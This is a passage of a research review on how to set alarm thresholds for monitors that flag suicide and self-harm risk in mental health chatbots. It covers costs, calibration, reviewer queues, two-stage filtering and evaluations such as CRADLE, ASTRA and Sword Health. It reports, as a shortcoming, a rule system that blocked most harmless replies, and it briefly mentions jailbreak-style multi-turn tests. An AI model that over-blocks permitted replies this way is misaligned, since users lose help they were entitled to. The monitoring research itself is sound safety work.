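The right-hand side is the threshold. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. The monitor should therefore flag many conversations that are probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this rule and gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

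A team can weigh missed crises against false alarms without putting a price on either. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes CMD-1, a crisis detector at Cerebral, a US telehealth company that employed some of the researchers. The researchers asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss. After discussion, the group settled on 20, which implies a threshold of 4.8%, but CMD-1 ran at 1%.

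The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold implies how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a developer who picks a threshold because it "looked about right" has decided how to weigh missed crises against false alarms without knowing it.

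C(miss) is easy to overstate. It should include only the harm that an alert could have prevented, because some users will come to harm even when a clinician reaches them. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through a case of suspected ovarian cancer. It assigns a harm of 95 to a missed cancer, 15 to a detected cancer and 5 to needless surgery. Detection therefore prevents 80 units of harm, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%.

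A threshold of 4.8% describes the least worrying conversation that the monitor still flags. Positive predictive value is an average over all flagged conversations, including those with a stated plan, so more than 4.8% of alerts can be right. To decide whether to lower a threshold, a developer needs to look separately at the alerts that the change would add.

Suppose a lower threshold would raise sensitivity from 95% to 99% and reduce specificity from 99% to 97%. In the example of 10,000 conversations, the monitor would catch four more people in crisis and raise 198 more false alarms, or about 50 for each additional person caught. A service that considers a missed crisis 20 times as bad as a false alarm should reject the change, and one that considers it 99 times as bad should accept it.

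The "net benefit" used in decision curve analysis leads to the same result. It is calculated by dividing the false alarms by the cost ratio and subtracting the result from the true alerts. Decision curve analysis also divides by the number of people, which doesn't affect the comparison. At a ratio of 20, the original threshold scores 95 − 99/20, or about 90, and the lower threshold scores 99 − 297/20, or about 84. At a ratio of 99, the original threshold scores 94 and the lower one scores 96.

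### When a score of 5% does not mean 5%

The cost rule works only if p is a true probability. A monitor is calibrated if about five in every 100 conversations it scores at 5% are dangerous, and likewise for other scores. Many monitors rank conversations well without being calibrated.

In medicine, poor calibration has had large effects on how many people a threshold selects. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models for predicting heart disease and stroke that ranked patients almost equally well. At the same 20% threshold, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

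Monitors are especially prone to overestimating risk because of how developers train them. Crises are rare, so developers usually add extra examples to the training data. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the probabilities afterwards, provided that prevalence is the only thing that differs between training and use. In odds, the correction is

true odds = scored odds × (odds of danger in use / odds of danger in training)

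Suppose half of the training conversations were dangerous, but only 1% of conversations in actual use are. A raw score of 50% then means a 1% probability of danger, and a score of 90% means about 8%. To flag conversations with a true probability of 4.8% or more, the developer has to set the score threshold at 83%. Setting it at 4.8% would flag conversations with as little as about a one in 2,000 chance of being dangerous.

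Crisis messages made up 32% of Cerebral's training data but only 0.55% of the messages patients sent during live use. Swaminathan and colleagues found that the model overestimated risk in live use, which they considered acceptable because overestimating causes false alarms rather than missed crises. That is reasonable as long as reviewers can keep up with the alerts.

Language models trained to detect unsafe text have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between several models' confidence and how often they were right. The best model's gap was nearly nine percentage points, and some of the strongest classifiers had larger gaps. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a safety filter's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, the smallest gap was about 21 points. These gaps are averages over all scores, and the error near 5% may be smaller.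 Still, a developer who wants to use a 1% or 5% threshold can't rely on the model's own probabilities without checking them.

Calibration matters most near the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that recalibrating a score gives the greatest benefit if and only if the result is calibrated at the threshold, so a developer can focus on conversations that score near it. Checking the whole range takes far more labelling. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. At a prevalence of 1%, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random conversations to find 200 dangerous ones.

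### A separate threshold for each level

The harms weighed in the rule depend on the response an alert triggers. A needless review takes a few minutes of a supervisor's time and the user never notices, but a needless intervention may cut off a conversation late at night, alarm a relative and teach the user not to mention suicide again. Wynants and colleagues similarly argue that doctors should require a higher risk before invasive surgery than before a scan.

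Suppose a needless review counts as one unit of harm and the review of a truly dangerous conversation prevents 20 units. The threshold for review is then 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%. To decide between review and immediate intervention, designers should count only how the two differ. If a needless intervention does 10 units more harm than a needless review, and acting at once prevents 30 units more harm than acting hours later, the threshold for intervention is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on, but people can at least use the method to find where they disagree.

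Some economic evidence supports treating each response separately. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, cite an analysis of US primary care that assumed 95% specificity. Offering safety planning and phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more staff time, the figure was 1.7%. Both figures are positive predictive values, not risk thresholds for individual patients, but they show that an alert can be cost-effective even when its predictive value is low.

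Seyedsalehi and Fazel would prefer services to use the probability itself instead of sorting people into high and low risk. Users with probabilities of 4.7% and 4.9% have nearly the same risk, but a cutoff between them means only one gets a review. Wynants and colleagues accept fixed groups where staff must act fast, as in emergency medicine. A monitor can do both, using levels to set the response and the score to order alerts within each level.

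### Reviewers as a limit

The cost rule assumes that someone reads every alert promptly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model tasks that wait for scarce human attention and use a standard formula for the average wait:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up, and c measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that ρ is below 1.

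The table applies it to a single reviewer's post, staffed day and night, with c equal to 1 and an average review time of six minutes, so the post can clear 240 alerts a day.

| Alerts per day | Share of time in use (ρ) | Average wait before anyone reads the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 192 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 216 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 228 | 95% | 114 minutes |
| 240 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

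Increasing the number of alerts from 216 to 228 a day more than doubles the wait for everyone. If reviewers read alerts in order of arrival, someone with a suicide plan for that night waits behind people who are only tired. A lower threshold can therefore catch a few more people in danger but delay help for everyone in danger whom the monitor was already catching.

The monitor with 99% specificity, which raises 194 alerts a day, would keep this post busy 81% of the time, with an average wait of about 25 minutes. The monitor with 97% specificity raises 392 alerts a day, but the post can clear only 240, so the backlog grows by 152 a day. After a week, the backlog is more than 1,000 alerts, and a new alert waits over four days. Real services would probably do worse than these averages, because alerts are likely to bunch at certain hours.

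Grading the alerts greatly shortens the wait for the most urgent ones. Suppose one alert in ten is at the top level and the reviewer always takes those first, without interrupting a review already under way. At 228 alerts a day, the standard formula for queues with priorities gives an average wait of about six minutes for the top level and 126 minutes for the rest. The benefit depends on correct grading, since a user in immediate danger whose message is placed in the review level waits slightly longer than they would without grading.

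Reviewers may also work differently when a lower threshold lengthens their queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue does best to check only the riskier items and spend less time on each. The model concerns AI-written drafts rather than alerts about people, and it describes what is efficient, which may differ from what reviewers do. But if clinicians behave similarly, lowering the official threshold could lead them to raise the one they apply in practice. Experiments on alert fatigue address this more directly.

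*SARC* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act on their own, requires designers to set the escalation rule and the staffing together. If nobody can review an action while it is still reversible, the software must refuse to take it. A chatbot could similarly switch to a prewritten crisis response and offer the 988 line when the expected wait for a clinician exceeds a set limit.

Another option is to set the threshold according to how many alerts clinicians have time to review. Ash's auditors did this when they raised their threshold because clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health systems using suicide prediction models often set thresholds by rank, weighing accuracy against capacity and how well the intervention works. In the example of 10,000 conversations,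 flagging the top 1% of each day's scores gives 100 alerts, and the top 5% gives 500. This makes the workload predictable, but the number of alerts stays the same even on a day when twice as many users are in danger.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total review time in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, so that overload doesn't make reviews superficial. In its scheme, reviewers take submissions in the order they arrive, which would be dangerous for crisis alerts. A service with a cap would also need somewhere to send urgent cases once the hours ran out.

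### Filtering twice

A service can reduce false alarms without adding reviewers by having a slower checker check whatever a fast filter flags, as Sword Health does. Human reviewers then see only the conversations that both have flagged.

In the same 10,000 conversations, a filter with 98% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 98 of the 100 dangerous conversations and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The checker has to read these 1,088 conversations, about 11% of the total. If the checker has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the flagged conversations, it keeps 93 of the 98 dangerous ones and 50 of the 990 harmless ones.

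| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the filter | 98 | 990 |
| Also flagged by the checker | 93 | 50 |

The pair has a positive predictive value of 65%, and reviewers need 14.3 hours a day. Compared with the single monitor at 99% specificity, it saves about five hours of reading but misses two more people. Its overall sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities, 0.98 × 0.95 = 93%. The checker cannot catch anyone the filter missed, so the filter should have a very low threshold.

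Cerebral's detector first checks messages against a list of 275 words and phrases, then runs a statistical model on those that match. In a month of live messages, about 6% of those that matched the list were real crises, compared with 66% of those the model then flagged.

The calculation assumes that the checker is as accurate on conversations the filter flagged as on ordinary ones. Often it won't be, because the filter's false alarms are the confusing cases, such as song lyrics, grief and dark jokes. If developers measured the 95% specificity on all conversations, the checker alone would wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. In the worst case, all 495 are among the 990 that the filter also wrongly flagged. Reviewers would then get 495 false alarms a day instead of 50, and the positive predictive value would be about 16%.

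Shared misses have the opposite effect. If the checker would miss five of the 100 dangerous conversations, and the filter's two misses are among them, the pair misses five in total rather than seven. Shared misses were the main worry when a chatbot and a monitor each had a chance to catch the danger, but shared false alarms do more damage in a chain where both parts must agree before anyone is alerted. Developers should therefore measure the checker on conversations that the filter has flagged.

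### One calibrated threshold for a conversation in progress

A monitor that scores a conversation after every message has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has about a 2% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The threshold should therefore limit the error rate per conversation rather than per message.

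*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to choose an alarm threshold. A separate model gives a safety score after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. High scores mean safety, so raising the threshold produces more alarms. The method limits the false alarm risk, the probability that a safe sequence ever sets off an alarm.

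The developer first collects n harmless conversations with reliable labels. For each possible threshold, the developer counts how many would have set off an alarm and calls this number k. The method selects the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 199 harmless conversations and a limit of 5%, k can be at most nine. To set the threshold, the developer can rank the lowest score from each conversation in ascending order and take the tenth. If there are no ties, exactly nine of these scores fall below it. The added 1 in the formula stands for the next, unseen conversation, which might also set off a false alarm.

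This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 199 conversations the developer might have collected. An unlucky set can still give a threshold with more than 5% false alarms. A stricter version keeps false alarms under the limit for all but a small, preset share of possible sets, but it requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data.

The method can limit misses instead. The developer then needs dangerous conversations and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies the same inequality, with k counting misses. Even if k is zero, a 5% limit requires at least 19 dangerous conversations and a 1% limit requires 99. At a prevalence of 1%, reviewers would have to read about 9,900 random conversations to find 99. This guarantee matters more for a crisis monitor than the limit on false alarms, but it takes more work to obtain. Neither guarantee limits the other kind of error, so a monitor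 that never raised an alarm would meet the false alarm limit while missing every dangerous conversation.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on step-by-step answers to mathematics problems, single harmful requests, and multi-turn conversations in which people tried to make a language model misbehave. The false alarm rate stayed within the limit on all three. They also compared the method with the e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that tests the whole series of scores. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuator caught more wrong answers but much later than the simple threshold, which typically raised its alarm about halfway through an answer.

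The share of failures the monitor caught depended heavily on the model that supplied the scores. With a model trained for the task, it caught nearly all the harmful single-turn outputs. In the multi-turn conversations, the closest of the three settings to a mental health chatbot, it used a general safety model and caught fewer than 80% of failures. In mathematics, the team tried replacing the separate scoring model with the answering model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, this reduced the share of errors caught from over 90% to around 50%.

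The team tested only on mathematics the version that limits misses. Misses stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate was high when the limit was low. Ranking cases well also doesn't ensure useful alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that PrefixGuard, an earlier monitor for AI agents, ranked cases well but didn't give usable first alerts at low false alarm rates.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the labelled and new conversations come from the same source, so their order carries no information. This assumption applies to whole conversations, as in a similar proof in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026), so messages within a conversation can depend on each other to any degree.

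This assumption can fail when the mix of users changes. Suppose 4% of the harmless conversations used for calibration were about bereavement, and the monitor flagged half of these because they mention death. It flagged 3% of the others, so the overall false alarm rate was 4.9%, just within the limit. The company then signs up a bereavement charity, and bereavement's share of harmless conversations rises to 30%. With the same software and threshold, the false alarm rate is now 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 3%, or about 17%. On 9,900 harmless conversations a day, false alarms rise from about 480 to about 1,700.

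A change in prevalence alone would change the positive predictive value but wouldn't break the guarantee, because the limit applies only to harmless conversations. New slang, a new age group or an update to the scoring model could break the guarantee.

Some methods don't need exchangeability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one called conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk by adjusting as errors are found and makes no assumptions about where the data come from. Reviewers find false alarms every day, but a missed crisis comes to light only if someone reads the conversation or the user comes to harm.

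### Checking the conversations that nobody flagged

The remedy is to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. They will often find no missed crises, and a short calculation shows how reassuring that result is.

Suppose a share q of unflagged conversations is dangerous. The probability that a random one is harmless is 1 − q, and the probability that n of them are all harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on q is the value at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

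(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no dangerous conversations in a sample of 300 unflagged ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged conversations are dangerous. With a sample of 600, the bound is 0.5%.

These percentages are less reassuring than they sound. The monitor with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity leaves 9,806 conversations unflagged each day, and five of them are dangerous. If reviewers read 600 of these and found no danger, that would show only that probably no more than 49 of the 9,806 are dangerous. If there were 49, the monitor would be catching 95 of 144 people in danger, a sensitivity of 66%. To lower the limit from 49 to the true figure of about five, reviewers would have to read around 6,000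 conversations, which takes 600 hours, and find no misses. They would have only about a 5% chance of finding none, because a sample that size would contain three misses on average.

The Ash audit included too few conversations with risk to measure missed crises precisely. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from the full set, flagged or not, and counted a failure when a user at risk got no crisis resources from either the chatbot or the separate classifier. They found no failures, which puts the failure rate below 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample contained any risk, so that bound alone does not rule out failures in about half of the conversations with risk. The judge caught all six dangerous conversations, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

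Reviewers can find more misses in the same amount of time by also sampling conversations just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Ash's auditors checked 318 conversations in that range and found no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.94% on the failure rate for that group. This can't replace the random sample, because some of the worst misses may be in conversations that the monitor rated completely safe.

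The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the sample contains one miss and 6.3/n if it contains two. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise danger whenever they read it. If they recognise only 90% of dangerous conversations, the bound for a clean sample becomes 3.3/n. A service can build its sample gradually by reading 20 unflagged conversations a day, which takes two hours a day and gives 600 in a month. It has to restart the count whenever the monitor, the threshold or the mix of users changes.

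## Tests of monitors on written and simulated conversations

Real conversations would be the best test of a monitor, but Szoke and colleagues tested ASTRA on invented ones because real ones are confidential and few contain any danger. Other teams have used conversations simulated by language models, or single posts from public forums. Researchers can then include as many crises as they want and label everything. They learn a fair amount about missed crises, but much less about false alarms.

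### The CRADLE benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, which lets researchers compare systems. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit posts from forums about suicide, self-harm, rape, sexual harassment and domestic violence, and from broader forums about depression and loneliness. It has 600 posts for testing and 420 for development. Sword Health based its simulated patients on CRADLE posts, and Sona's developers also tested their monitor on the benchmark.

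Four mental health professionals labelled the posts as "no crisis" or as one or more of seven crisis types (active suicidal ideation, passive suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse). They also marked each crisis as ongoing or past, because someone who describes childhood abuse needs a different response from someone in danger now.

In the first three rounds of 60 posts each, two people labelled every post independently, and the team used their disagreements to improve the rules. After that, one person labelled each post. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In the third round, kappa was 1.00 for ongoing active ideation and 0.92 for ongoing passive ideation, but about zero for past ideation and past self-harm. The past labels were so rare that one or two disagreements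 could reduce kappa to about zero. A statistic less sensitive to rarity was above 0.9 for all of them.

CRADLE's labellers marked a crisis only when the post contained clear evidence, so a cautious monitor tested on it loses points for flagging ambiguous posts that a supervisor might want to see. Byun and colleagues also label suicidal ideation "active" only when there is explicit intent, a method or preparation, whereas clinicians usually call any thought of killing oneself active. A monitor that scores well on CRADLE's categories could therefore still put people on the wrong alert level.

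A senior psychologist later rechecked 131 of the 600 test posts, chosen because their human labels differed from the answers given by GPT and Claude models. This will have caught some labelling errors, but nobody rechecked posts on which the labeller and the models had made the same mistake, so these models' scores are probably slightly too high.

The best single models of 2025 gave exactly the right set of labels for about 82% of posts, and a majority vote of three models for 84.5%. One recurring error was mistaking passive ideation for active ideation. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid answer for 14 posts because a content filter blocked them. ASTRA's developers had to replace a similar filter before their model could process any text about suicide. In a live system, a blocked message should probably count as an alert, since the filter is most likely to block the most explicit messages.

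### Sword Health's classifier, checker and protocol

In the Sword Health study, Areias and colleagues tuned a small classifier to miss as little as possible. It screens every message and labels it as safe, self-harm or harm to others. GPT-5-chat then checks the flagged messages and discards figures of speech, academic discussion, and accounts of past events without any sign of current danger. If it confirms a risk, the chatbot's written guidance is to acknowledge the disclosure, name the safety concern, offer crisis resources when danger is imminent, and continue the conversation. The tested version guided the chatbot but did not alert a person. Nine of the study's ten authors work for Sword Health, and the tenth has received a fee from the company as a scientific adviser.

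The team first tested the classifier and the checker on single messages. On a general safety dataset from NVIDIA, the checker cut false alarms from 10% of harmless messages to under 2%, while sensitivity fell from 89% to 88%. On CRADLE posts, the checker cut false alarms only from 7.5% to 5.9%. This fits the earlier warning that messages a filter wrongly flags can also be hard for the checker to judge.

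For the main test, language models turned CRADLE posts into 200 patient profiles and simulated these patients in conversations with two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Five US psychologists from outside the company labelled every user message between them, with three to five reading each conversation. A conversation counted as dangerous if at least one psychologist saw a current risk in it.

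Of the 400 conversations with the system switched on, 264 were dangerous by this rule. The system's sensitivity was 0.92 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.95) and its specificity was 0.85 (0.78 to 0.91), so it wrongly flagged about 20 of the 136 harmless conversations. The next table shows when the system raised its first alert in the dangerous conversations. The last row is calculated from the others.

| First alert, compared with the psychologists | Conversations | Share of 264 |
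|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 | 1.9% |
| At the same turn | 146 | 55.3% |
| One turn later | 37 | 14.0% |
| Two or more turns later | 55 | 20.8% |
| Never | 21 | 8.0% |

In 29% of the dangerous conversations, the chatbot either continued for at least two turns before receiving safety guidance or never received any. The sensitivity of 0.92 does not reflect these delays, because it counts late alerts as successes.

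For single turns, sensitivity was only 0.57 and specificity was 0.96. Areias and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity partly to the subjectivity of judging exactly when risk appears. The sensitivity figure also counts every dangerous turn, including those after the first alert, when another alert may add little. The timing table better shows how long users wait.

All of the roughly 20 false alarms were about harm to others, so the study reports a specificity of 1.00 for self-harm, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. That interval is too narrow because it comes from resampling the same conversations, none of which had a false alarm for self-harm. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 252 conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

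Changing the labels changed the results considerably, even though the system's output stayed the same. When the team counted a message as dangerous only if most raters did, precision (positive predictive value) stayed at 1.00 for self-harm but fell from 0.84 to 0.55 for harm to others. Nearly half of the alerts about violence, abuse or neglect were therefore ones that most of the psychologists would not have raised. Overall specificity fell from 0.85 to 0.70.

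The psychologists also rated how the chatbots handled the danger, with and without the system. Under-escalation meant an incomplete or weak safety response, and over-escalation meant more urgency than the message warranted. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between raters and conversations.

| Rating of the response | GPT-5-chat, system off | GPT-5-chat, system on | Qwen3.5-27B, system off | Qwen3.5-27B, system on |
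|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Under-escalation | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Over-escalation | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| No meaningful safety response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The study's strongest result is that written guidance brought a weaker chatbot up to the level of a stronger one, with no clear rise in over-escalation. The estimates are rough, though. For GPT-5-chat, the improvement in proper escalation could be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. The psychologists did not know that they were comparing two versions, but some may have noticed the guided style.

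The table also leaves out two groups of users. The psychologists rated escalation only in conversations they considered dangerous, so nobody measured how the guided chatbot treated people whom the system had wrongly flagged. Both versions of a conversation were identical until the first confirmed alert, so the comparison cannot show any benefit for users whose danger the system missed.

### ASTRA and the chatbot's own errors

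ASTRA uses the language model GPT-5-chat to apply instructions from three licensed clinicians to a whole conversation. The 100 test conversations ran from about 15 to 60 turns and were written by clinicians, whom Szoke and colleagues asked to make roughly half of the risk behaviours subtle. Two raters labelled every conversation, and a third settled their disagreements, which affected 49 of the 800 ratings.

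Specificity was at least 0.98 in every category. Sensitivity varied much more, as the table shows with 95% confidence intervals.

| Danger | In the user's messages | In the chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.00 (0.84–1.00) | 0.74 (0.54–0.90) |
| Harm to others | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) | 0.93 (0.68–1.00) |
| Flirting | 1.00 (0.79–1.00) | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) |
| Misuse by the user, or rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the chatbot | 0.85 (0.55–0.98) | 0.68 (0.46–0.85) |

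Based on the figures, ASTRA appears to have found all 21 user disclosures of self-harm but only 17 of 23 poor responses to such disclosures. With so few cases, the intervals overlap slightly, and the true gap in detection rates could be small.

A real gap is plausible because a disclosure is visible in the user's words, whereas a response may be poor because of something the chatbot left out. Clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with general-purpose chatbots in the VERA-MH study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, whose authors work for the mental health company Spring Health. In 53% of their ratings on clarifying risk, they judged the chatbot potentially harmful because it had failed to confirm whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

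The same study found that four language models used as judges caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviours that clinicians considered highly harmful, not far from ASTRA's 74%. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports higher sensitivity, from 91.5% to 95.2%, for a model whose scores on 100 counselling dialogues were compared with those of two experts. The model and the experts agreed on about 80% of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. That combination implies that most of the dialogues were harmful, and a judge that flags almost everything will do well on such a sample.

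The test conditions also favored ASTRA. The people who wrote the conversations knew the titles of the eight categories and wrote examples of them, and the raters worked from the same instructions as ASTRA. The results therefore show that the model can apply a shared set of definitions, but not whether real users express danger in ways that those definitions leave out. Szoke and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that ASTRA is ready for use.

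Halfway through, the team revised the instructions to include potential harm to minors. Sensitivity for rude or inappropriate chatbot remarks then dropped from 0.79 to 0.55. Each half had only about a dozen such cases, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Rewording the instructions had a clearer effect in a larger experiment.

### Rules written by clinicians

A language model that judges a reply usually gives a verdict without a reliable account of how it got there. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to make every verdict traceable. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both members of the team at the University of California, Irvine, settled on four checks:

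- If the user is in crisis or talks about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911.
- If the user's distress or impairment is at least moderate, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medication that it names.
- When the subject is self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give numerical targets.

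The system asks a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, sixteen factual questions about the user's message and the chatbot's reply, such as whether the user indicates a crisis. A simple text search replaces the model's answer on whether 988 or 911 appears. Fixed rules then use the sixteen answers to decide whether to let the reply pass, add a line suggesting professional help, or replace the reply with a fallback message. The team used a program that proves logical statements to check that the rules were consistent. The proofs do not check whether the answers are correct, and most of the answers come from the language model.

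When the model cannot determine a fact, the system defaults to the answer that indicates greater danger, so an unclear crisis signal counts as a crisis and unclear distress counts as high distress. The developers introduced this default, and the clinicians kept it after seeing its drawbacks.

The team compared the system with an AI judge that used the same Llama model and rules but gave its verdict in one step. The two reached the same outcome in 104 (35%) of 294 single exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Part of the disagreement arose because the judge faulted 55 of the 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911 for lacking a crisis resource. When asked separately whether those 55 replies contained one, the same model answered yes for 54, so a language model can evidently identify a fact correctly and still fail to use it in a verdict.

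The judge, however, raised fewer false crisis alarms. Among 81 exchanges that the clinicians labeled as breaking no crisis rule, the rule system raised a false alarm in 39 (48.1%) and the judge in 23 (28.4%). Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations, but 13 cases are far too few to compare their sensitivity. Among 50 plainly harmless exchanges, the rule system blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked 4.

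The clinicians then narrowed the definition of acute distress, among other changes to the instructions, and the team reworded the factual questions to match. After this revision, the share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0% on 500 borderline prompts from a benchmark that tests chatbots for overcaution. The new rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 additional blocks. Most of the rest came from the rewording, which left the model unable to determine whether some users were in acute distress, and the default treated each of these uncertain answers as a crisis.

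Lyu and colleagues could trace all this because the system records every fact and rule behind a verdict. That is an advantage over the judge, but it didn't help the people receiving the replies, since only 56 of the 500 passed unchanged. The team concludes that the system is not ready for users.

Sending uncertain cases to a person instead would have put 431 of the same 500 prompts (86%) into human review. Treating uncertain facts as harmless would have cut the blocked replies to 24, but the prompts had no crisis labels, so nobody knows how many crises this would miss. A graded system could send a case to review when a crisis signal is uncertain and ignore uncertainty about milder distress, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

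### An inconsistent crisis message in ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. It shows some users a banner with a message that help is available and a link to the 988 line. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a statement from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where most of the researchers work, confirms that the designers meant ChatGPT Health to direct users to the line in response to suicide risk.

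A few days after the release, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tried 14 written descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. They varied details such as race and sex, which produced 224 responses. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 descriptions, and it was not more likely to appear when the risk was more serious. It appeared more reliably for a person who had no method in mind than for people who did. In one case, adding normal medical test results stopped it from appearing, although the suicidal thoughts were the same.

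The researchers recorded only whether the banner appeared, so a missing banner does not show that the chatbot's answer was bad. They tested the product over three days, and OpenAI may have changed it since. The pattern is still worrying for anyone designing alert levels, because a monitor that responds to mild danger but misses severe danger is much harder to plan around than one that misses vague hints.

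The test format may also have affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a fixed template that made the chatbot choose one of four levels of urgency. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave other models the original study's medical cases in several formats. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of answers with the original template, and in 50% when the cases were reworded as a patient might write them and the models answered in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health or its banner, so their results do not overturn the finding about crisis messages. But the results suggest that researchers should present a case in several ways before treating one error rate as a property of the system.

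### What crisis-rich test sets leave out

About two thirds of the Sword Health conversations and 69% of the CRADLE test posts were dangerous. In the Sword Health test, 92% of alerts were correct. If 1% of conversations were dangerous, as in the earlier example of 10,000 conversations a day, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 92 true alerts and 1,485 false alarms a day, so only about 6% of alerts would be correct. Given the confidence interval for specificity, the number of false alarms could range from about 900 to about 2,200 a day.

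ASTRA raised no false alarms in 79 conversations without any user self-harm. The lower confidence limit on its specificity is still 0.95, so it could raise anywhere from zero to nearly 500 false alarms a day. To show that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one harmless conversation in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, far more than any of these tests included.

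A larger sample of the same kind would not be enough either, because the harmless conversations have to resemble those in actual use. Sword Health's came from forum posts about distress and abuse, which may be harder to judge than a typical chat about sleep or work, so its false alarm rate in actual use could be lower than 15%. ASTRA's harmless conversations could be too easy, because clinicians inventing transcripts will not think of all the song lyrics, jokes and second-hand stories that people type.

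Simulated crises have a similar problem, since language models instructed to act out a severe crisis evidently don't always sound like someone in one. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated how realistically the simulated users communicated at an average of 2.9 out of 5. In 59 ratings, the clinicians judged a user's suicide risk to be different from what the designers had intended, and in 53 of those they judged it to be lower.

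### Clinicians disagree about danger too

All of these scores depend on what clinicians consider dangerous or harmful, and clinicians often disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and researchers usually want at least 0.4. They agreed least on replies about suicide and self-harm.

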